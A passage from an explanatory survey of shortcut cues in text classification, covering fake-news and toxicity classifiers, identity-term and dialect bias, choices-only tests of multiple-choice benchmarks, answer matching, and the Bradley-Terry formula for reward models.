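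DistilBERT did better than the word-based classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics, where its average precision fell by 12.9 points. There, it found nearly all the fake articles but also labelled about 77% of the real ones as fake. It still usually ranked fake articles above real ones (ROC-AUC 0.9654), so a different cut-off would have prevented many of these errors. Nothing in the training data would have shown that the cut-off was wrong, because DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training topics. Across five training runs with different random seeds, its average precision on new topics averaged 0.861 and never reached the word-based classifier's 0.9475.

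The test on later dates did not expose the shortcut, presumably because the publishers' styles had changed little. The test on new topics may also have changed the publications or periods, since these may differ between subject categories.

In a final test, Verma trained the models on the whole corpus and applied them to LIAR, a dataset of short political statements with PolitiFact's verdicts. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. All three models were less accurate than the majority baseline of 56.4%.

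The models had evidently not learned a general ability to recognise false claims. But the failure does not prove that they relied only on the publishers' styles, because LIAR differs from the news corpus in much more than its sources. Its statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles. A classifier that had learned a real sign of unreliable reporting, such as a lack of named sources, could not use it on a single sentence. Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the type of text.

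LIAR is also difficult because, in the judgment of Thibault and colleagues, more than a quarter of its claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search, often for lack of essential context. Without a search, GPT-4's F1 on LIAR was only 50.7%, though with a different grouping of the labels.

Verma proposes repeating the test on full-length articles from another collection. A better training set would include both true and false articles from the same publisher. The false ones could be articles that the publisher later corrected or retracted. The publisher's style would then no longer reveal the label.

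## Topic, function words and group names as cues in single-text classifiers

The news classifiers that Verma tested read one text at a time, so there was no separate premise, reason or claim to remove. Researchers can still test such classifiers on part of the input by keeping some words and deleting the rest. A small, apparently unimportant subset is often enough to predict the label better than chance. It is harder to say whether these classifiers are doing anything wrong, because the topic or tone of a comment may be fair evidence for its label, whereas nobody can judge entailment without a premise.

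### Header words in newsgroup posts

20 Newsgroups is a popular test collection of about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts in the atheism group from posts in the Christianity group. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the influential words in one decision they examined included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the technical header above the message. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Labelling every post with that word "atheism" and guessing at random on the rest would be right about 61% of the time (0.22 × 0.99 + 0.78 × 0.5).

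Ribeiro and colleagues found these words with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method needs no access to the inside of the classifier and explains one decision at a time:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability f(z) that it gives for the label in question.
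3. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model g that adds up one number for each word present, using only a few words, so that the weighted error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.
5. Report those few words and their numbers as the explanation.

For the sentence "I hate this movie", the copies with words removed would include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". If the classifier's answer changes only when "hate" is missing, LIME gives that word nearly all the weight. The blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, includes this example and another in which a newsgroup classifier with a test accuracy of 92.4% assigned one post a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism group. LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", the protocol that carries newsgroup posts. Without those two words, the probability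 should drop to about 0.31, which would change the answer to Christianity.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects to estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere. They compared the classifier with a second one, trained after someone had deleted many of the suspicious words by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
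| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The deleted words do not explain the whole drop, since the second classifier also lost almost 20 points. Web pages differ from discussion posts in many ways, and the cleaning probably left some cues in place. Even without headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

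Online workers with no training in machine learning could use LIME's explanations to pick the better of two classifiers. In another experiment, workers marked words for deletion in three rounds, and the classifiers were retrained after each round. The process took about 11 minutes per classifier and, in the more successful version, removed about 200 words. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

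People can also misjudge which words are relevant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier for posts on electronics and cryptography, and found that the classifier looked credible on one document and arbitrary on another. The credible explanation listed "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper describes as relevant to the content. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent contributor to the cryptography group and Netcom was an internet provider, so both words were cues of the same kind as "Host".

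Whether such cues are legitimate depends on what the classifier is for. A program that files new posts into the right group could reasonably use the header or the writer's name, but these are not reasonable cues for a program meant to recognise atheist and Christian writing wherever it appears.

### Function words in reviews

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, trained BERT on six datasets after reducing each text to its stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffling them. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so chance was 50%. The last column of the table gives the share of BERT's accuracy above chance that remained.

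| Dataset | Full text | Stop words only | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2% | 68.7% | 42% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% | 30% |
| SST (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% | 24% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.6% | 77.3% | 57% |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4% | 57.8% | 16% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 78% |

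BoolQ's high share mainly reflects how little BERT learned from the full text. On the other datasets, the stop words gave away less, but always something. Simple counting did nearly as well on most of them. For each stop word w in a text, Liusie and colleagues compared its frequency P(w) in positive training texts with its frequency Q(w) in negative ones, and added up the logarithms:

score = Σ log [ P(w) / Q(w) ]

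Calling a text positive when the score was above zero gave accuracies between 57.5% and 70.4%.

Liusie and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that shuffled stop words should have no causal relationship with the label. Their list of stop words, like other standard lists, includes "not", and a reviewer who uses "not" often may well be complaining, whatever order the words appear in. The number of stop words also roughly reflects the length of a review, which has less to do with the writer's opinion. A second test without the negations would have separated the effect of negation from that of length.

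Liusie and colleagues tested whether models use stop words when they have the whole text. They trained two models on complete IMDB reviews and tested them on shuffled stop words alone. BERT scored 57.7%, well below the 68.7% it scored when trained on stop words. A model with the same architecture but no pretraining scored 60.0%.

The researchers then tested both models on complete texts from other sources. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% on IMDB to 82.1% on Rotten Tomatoes and 71.2% on the tweets. The other model's fell from 88.2% to 73.7% and 59.1%. On the tweets, its answers still followed the stop-word pattern of the IMDB reviews, although that pattern no longer matched the labels. BERT's answers followed it only slightly. Stop words therefore plausibly explain some of the other model's errors but few of BERT's. Accuracy on the tweets would probably have dropped somewhat anyway, because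 their labels concern emotions rather than a reviewer's opinion.

### Place names in translated speeches

Translations differ slightly from texts originally written in the same language. For instance, they may follow the grammar of the source language or use simpler wording. Linguists call these traces translationese. A classifier that detects translationese should work whatever the text is about, so topic is a spurious cue.

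In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) studied 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations from Spanish. BERT told the two apart with 92% accuracy. Earlier work had shown that BERT relied partly on place names, because the translations mentioned Spanish places and the originals German ones. Borah and colleagues called this "Clever Hans" behaviour and tried to measure how much of the accuracy it explained.

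They began without assuming which topics mattered. A program sorted the paragraphs into topics by their words, without seeing the labels. For each topic, the researchers counted whichever was more common, originals or translations, then added up these counts and divided by the total number of paragraphs M:

alignment = (1/M) · Σ max(originals in topic, translations in topic)

If every topic is half originals and half translations, the result is 0.5. If one of two equally sized topics is three-quarters originals and the other is three-quarters translations, it is 0.75. In the actual data it ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the program and the number of topics. Borah and colleagues propose using 0.62 as the baseline, or "topic floor", instead of 0.5.

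Borah and colleagues describe 0.62 as an upper bound on what topic could contribute, but it is a rough estimate. The highest value came from a program that found 207 topics. With about 200 paragraphs in each, chance alone would produce an alignment of about 0.53, because even a random group is rarely split exactly in half. But a classifier trained on the labels could find topical cues that an unsupervised program misses. Borah and colleagues also note that some "topics" may reflect real translationese, such as certain verb forms.

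Their second approach was to hide known cues. They used a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, so that "John will go to Berlin" became a sentence about a person going to a place. When they trained and tested BERT on the masked text, its accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. They concluded that names explain only a small part of its success.

However, the masking was incomplete. The program found only 42% of the names in a hand-labelled sample, and "alpen" (Alps) remained one of the strongest signs of an original.

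A more drastic test gives better evidence that BERT had learned something about translation. The researchers replaced every word with its grammatical category, such as "adverb" or "article", and trained a smaller version of BERT on the result. It still reached 78% without place names or other topic words.

Some of the grammatical signs may be specific to this collection. When the names were masked, past-tense forms typical of written German were among the strongest signs of a translation. The original speeches were transcripts of spoken German, whereas the translators may have preferred a more written style. This difference between the two groups is real, but it might not help identify a translated novel.

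### Group names in toxic comments

A toxicity classifier estimates whether a comment is rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a discussion. Websites can use its scores to delete comments or send them to a human moderator. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the moderation service Perspective.

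Their training data was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments with each term that were toxic:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
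|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

People often used "gay" as an insult on these pages, so the word did correlate with toxicity. But a classifier that treats the word itself as toxic will mislabel comments that use it in other ways.

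To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all …") and half harmless ("I am …"). This gave 77,000 test sentences in which only the choice of group varied. For each term t, they calculated the false positive rate FPRₜ, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier called toxic. They then added up how far these rates were from the overall rate:

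Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the overrepresented terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The sum of the gaps fell from 74.13 to 52.94, whereas it was 77.72 when the same number of random passages was added instead. With 51 terms, the sum for one classifier cannot exceed 51, so these figures are probably totals over the ten training runs, which would mean the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before, with a ROC-AUC of 0.959 compared with 0.960.

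The gaps were smaller but still considerable, and the templates are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments labeled with the groups they mention.

Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used counterfactual edits to expose the same error. Classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. They tested three corrections, including "blindness", which hides the identity terms from the classifier. This is a blunt solution because, although a group's name is poor evidence that a comment is hostile, a classifier may need the name to identify whom an attack concerns.

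### African American English and the annotators' labels

Dialect can have the same effect as a group's name. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly labeled tweets "offensive" (in the smaller collection) or "abusive" (in the larger), along with their overall accuracy.

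| Collection and dialect | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller: African American English | 46.3% | 94.3% |
| Smaller: White-aligned English | 9.0% | 87.5% |
| Larger: African American English | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| Larger: White-aligned English | 4.5% | 82.7% |

In the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English overall, even though it wrongly called almost half of the inoffensive tweets offensive. Its overall accuracy could still be high because so many of the tweets in that dialect were labelled offensive. The classifiers made the opposite error more often with White-aligned English. In the larger collection, they wrongly labelled 30.5% of such tweets as harmless, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

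The pattern also appeared outside the training collections. On tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the classifier trained on the smaller collection was about 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet "offensive" as a White author's.

These error rates assume that the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators mistook dialect for hostility, a classifier that learned their mistake would be scored as correct for repeating it. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race.

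Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of them were White. Sap and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the revised labels, so the effect on automatic moderation remained unknown. Still, the experiment shows that part of the problem lies in the labels. Swear words are legitimate evidence of an abusive tone, but the strength of that evidence depends on who is speaking and to whom.

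### Moderation systems since 2024

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. They swapped group names in neutral sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black". In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

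Reliance on particular words also lets hostile comments through. ToxiGen is a set of mostly machine-written texts, some harmless and some expressing prejudice without slurs. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On human-written comments with more explicit abuse, it missed 20.9%. A service can therefore remove harmless comments by members of a targeted group while leaving up veiled attacks on them.

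Perspective still handled the word "gay" poorly almost nine years after Dixon and colleagues' study. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, so only about 15% of its flags on these texts were right. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight".

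Perspective is now being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models that receive a moderation policy in plain language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems, four built for moderation and four for general use, on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each slur was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used with pride or affection within the community. No system reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Explaining the difference between derogatory and reclaimed use in the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

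The systems in this test included GPT-4o and small models from about the same period, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The comparison was also uneven, because the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, whereas a moderation system that receives only a post isn't given this information. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to supply it for Italian and Spanish tweets by estimating from the tweet and the user's profile whether the author was LGBTQ+. Their system did about as well as an ordinary BERT classifier.

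Dialect also misleads emotion classifiers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best models predicted anger and disgust too often in African American English texts. GPT-4o-mini missed joy in these texts at least 3.5 times as often as in General American English texts.

Some of these errors also affect language models, because developers use toxicity classifiers to filter their training data. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested one such filter on examples of queer slang that annotators had found harmless, and it flagged 7.81% as toxic. HateBERT, a classifier for implicit hate speech, flagged 31.16%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

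## Multiple-choice tests: answering without the question

Answering a multiple-choice question is a classification task, because the model has to pick one of the options it receives. Unlike a toxicity classifier's labels, these options change with each question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with answering freely, where a model receives a question Q and writes a response that counts as right if it is in the set of all correct answers to Q. A multiple-choice item gives the model Q together with one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. The model only has to tell the correct answer from the distractors, so any consistent difference between them will help, even one that has nothing to do with Q.

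A choices-only test is a partial-input test that deletes the question and keeps the options. The options often reveal something about the missing question. Four dates, for instance, suggest that the question was about when something happened.

### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the benchmark was originally designed for free-form answers. To make grading easier, each question came with several correct and incorrect reference answers, many of them paraphrases of one another. A multiple-choice version reused these answers, typically with one correct option and four or five wrong ones.

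The paraphrased wrong options gave away the right one, which was often the only option that did not resemble the others. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the wrong options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Since only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song.

For *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner examined 256 of the questions. Always picking the odd one out would score 73%, against 22.4% for guessing. Also eliminating paraphrases would in theory raise the score to 79.6%, although Alex Cloud pointed out a logical flaw in Turner's labelling that may have made this figure slightly too high. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied both tricks without seeing the questions.

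Evans and his co-authors replaced the long list with two options. For each question they hand-picked one wrong answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, resembled the correct answer in length and form. They also argued that earlier scores were probably valid. If models had used the extra options as clues, strong models should have done better on the long list, but nearly all did better with two options.

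This argument is weak because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Clues could add ten points to the five-option score, and the two-option version would still look easier.

### A small model trained on the options

The options in the two-option version still contained clues to the answers. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without the question. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test items and tested on the other half. The last column of the table gives the model's lead over chance as a share of the largest possible lead.

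| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, after training | Share of possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a short text) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
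| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

GoldenSwag, a selection of better items from HellaSwag, shows how hard it is to clean a benchmark. Models that were merely prompted with the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better.

When shown only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with prompting alone and 41% after training, which let it learn patterns from the benchmark's own items. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that also sees the question may not use such patterns.

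Some of the patterns in TruthfulQA are easy to find. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negations. It separated true answers from false ones in the two-option version with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the number of negations. The paper's project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, partly because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions and "no" is often the right reply to such questions.

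Qwen3-4B may also have used stored facts. Many of TruthfulQA's options are complete statements, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine", and a model can judge whether they are true without seeing the question. On such items, a choices-only test is much like fact checking without evidence. A high score can come from stored facts as well as from wording, and the training experiment does not separate the two.

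### Distractors written by language models

Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models are easier to spot. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional distractors. This lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10%, but the trained classifier scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

A difference in authorship could explain this. Suppose a classifier recognises GPT-4 Turbo's wording and discards the six added options. It would score 25% by guessing among the remaining four. If it did as well on those four as the trained classifier did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured. But the two benchmarks do not contain the same questions, so the match may be partly luck.

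Authorship cannot be the whole explanation. When a language model wrote all the questions and options in an imitation of MMLU, the trained classifier scored 61%. The model may have worded the right and wrong options differently, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses for inference data. The medical benchmark MedHallu pairs conclusions from real research with false answers written by a language model. Namjoo and colleagues used their six features to separate the conclusions from the false answers with an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone.

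Implausible distractors are another possible cause, since a model can rule them out without the question. *BenchMarker*, which uses language models to check questions against rules for exam writers, flagged implausible distractors in 17% of the MMLU-Pro questions it sampled, compared with 7% for MMLU.

### Working out the missing question

Many researchers treat success without the question as a flaw in the test, but Balepur and colleagues argue that it can also come from real reasoning. In their 2025 study, they gave 12 language models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, which covers school science. The models received no training on these benchmarks. When shown only the answer options, all of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%.

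The study also compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning. With the full question, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With only the options, it did so in 15, and longer reasoning added little. If models usually had to work out the missing question step by step, reasoning should have helped more. But a model may be able to guess the question without written reasoning.

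To see how the models chose, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) from three models given ARC options without the questions. Some traces described shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common or guessed the question. In one trace, the model rejected an option because spiders do not eat grass. Students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways, and the knowledge they use is often what the exam is meant to test.

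Some traces included a guess at the question. On ARC, the guess matched the original question in 83% of cases where the model then chose the right option and in 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This difference does not prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model could first settle on an option for some other reason and then invent a question to fit it. If that option was right, the invented question would be more likely to match the original. The order of steps in a trace shows which came first only if the trace describes how the model really chose.

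Balepur and colleagues found that models mostly kept the same answer when asked to reason first, so the reasoning did not replace their usual behaviour. GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its reasoning trace more than 90% of the time. Both results would also be expected if the traces were justifications written after the choice.

In the third, more demanding check, the researchers altered the options of 42 ARC questions, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing it with nonsense. The three models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. However, the alterations were blatant, and a model that mentions a duplicated option may still not mention a slight preference for longer ones. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence".

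Leaked test data is another possible explanation, because ARC and MMLU have been public for years. A model that had memorised a question could identify it from its options and output the answer. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out. They note that none of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, but a model that had memorised a question imperfectly would also paraphrase it. In their earlier study of choices-only prompting, they found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the scores.

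Even if the models inferred the questions, their full scores could still depend too much on the options. Comparing scores with and without the question helps show whether they do. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question, so the options alone cannot explain their full scores. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, but the question helped noticeably more when they reasoned first. Natural language inference researchers have had the same dispute about models that succeed without the premise.

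### Choices-only scores from 2026

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested more recent models on an exam for candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts. The government published the exam's 11,990 four-option questions in July 2024. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code could recognise the right option without reading the question.

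Ovcharov first gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, on the 8,128 questions that remained. Other models then answered these questions from the options alone in August and November 2026.

| Model | Options only | Expected from position alone |
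|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |

The last column shows the score each model would get if it chose A, B, C and D at the same rates but ignored the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the items, and A was right for 29% of them, so its score looks better than chance even though the content of the options contributed almost nothing to it. That content contributed a great deal to the scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the items had passed a filter based on another model.

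These models also used the question when they had it. On a sample of 400 of the remaining test items, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question included.

To test for memorisation, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners make up the wording of distractors, so knowing the law is not enough to reproduce one exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the hidden distractors almost exactly and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, which suggests that both had seen some of the exam. But without the question, they were no more likely to answer those items correctly than the others. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain Gemini's score, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on few items. GPT-5.6, which had the highest score, did not take this test.

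Whether a model can answer without the question depends more on the form of the options than on the subject. Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 questions from LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams. The options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question, so a model can't judge them on their own. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% respectively with it.

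### Changing the options

Most multiple-choice questions cannot use options like LEXam's, so question writers have to make the options harder to tell apart. Balepur and colleagues give the example of an ARC question that asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

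The new version removes the old cue but may have introduced another. The model picked the bottle because it now seemed the odd one out, so looking for the outlier leads to a wrong answer. Ovcharov found a similar effect across 197 questions. Replacing their distractors with correct answers to other questions reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only score from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because someone could reverse the model's preference. But avoiding the model's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%, though a classifier trained on the new options might do better.

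Test writers need to know whether a question has a harmful shortcut before they rewrite it. In its choices-only check, *BenchMarker* also has the models guess the missing question, and it does not count an item as having a shortcut if the guess matches the original. On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly without the question for 83% of items, but only 6% still counted as having a shortcut when this condition was applied.

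The second figure is probably too low. TruthfulQA's options often repeat most of the question, so a model can easily reconstruct the question even if it chose an option because that option began with "No". A reconstruction that matches the question shows only that the model could have answered properly.

Language models are unreliable at repairing flawed test questions. The toolkit's developers asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to fix the writing errors it had found in TruthfulQA. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error into more than half of the questions.

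Adding options can also make a test harder by introducing a second correct answer. One question in MMLU-Pro asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer is "zero". A language model added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct. *BenchMarker* flagged errors of this kind in 22% of MMLU-Pro questions and 10% of MMLU questions.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five options from other questions to Turkish exam questions that already had five. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%, and for most of the newly wrong answers the model had chosen a borrowed option. Accuracy fell 24.4 points on questions that a program had flagged as negative, such as those asking which statement is false, and 5.9 points on the rest. A false statement borrowed from another question may be a correct answer to a negative one, so some of the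 fall reflects faulty questions rather than missing knowledge.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, reuse existing options instead of writing new ones. They group several questions about the same passage, combine the options into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. With five questions and 20 options, a distractor for one question may be the most plausible wrong answer to another, and it is harder to succeed by ruling out a few weak options.

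On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list of options did not cause the drop, since all the text models did at least as well as on the ordinary test when the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated answers. The weaker models seem to have relied more on eliminating options, though some of the combined options may have been acceptable answers to more than one question. The researchers used other language models to screen for such cases.

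### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options altogether. Their method, answer matching, has three steps:

1. Give the model the question without options and let it write an answer.
2. Give a second model the question, this answer and the reference answer.
3. Ask the second model whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The second model doesn't need to solve the question, which makes its task easier than judging an answer without a reference. To measure how well each method identifies correct free answers, the researchers used Scott's π:

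π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve on their own.

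For questions with answers in ordinary language, people graded 800 responses from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models used for answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

The low figure for multiple choice depends on what the test is meant to measure. Chandak and colleagues judge each method by how well it measures a model's ability to produce an answer, and recognising the right answer is easier. They accept that multiple choice reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests. They object when people treat the score as evidence of how well a model will answer questions without options, the kind most people ask.

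Answer matching does not suit every question. Many exam questions need their options to show what kind of answer the examiner wants, and others have several correct answers. Removing both kinds cut the datasets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matching model would wrongly accept vague replies or replies that give several answers at once.

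Removing the options does not solve the problem of leaked test data either, because a model that has memorised a question and its answer can reproduce the answer without the options. *BenchMarker* found 45% of its sample of MMLU questions online.

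## Reward models: how much depends on the answer alone

Answer matching needs a reference answer, and many requests, such as one for a letter of apology, have none. To train a language model on such requests, developers usually rely on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads a request with two answers and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to score any answer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

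Picking the preferred one of two answers is a classification task with a chance level of 50%. The request is an essential part of the input, since a good answer to one request may be useless for another. A partial-input test measures how often a reward model could pick the preferred answer without seeing the request.

### From preferences to scores

Most reward models learn with the Bradley-Terry formula. Let r(x, A) be the score of answer A to request x, and let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

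P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The last column of the table gives the cross-entropy penalty, −log P, if the person did prefer A.

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference d | Probability that A wins | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

Scores of 13 and 12 would give the same 73% as scores of 3 and 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as a measure of how good an answer is. Training only teaches the model which of two answers to the same request should score higher, and by how much.

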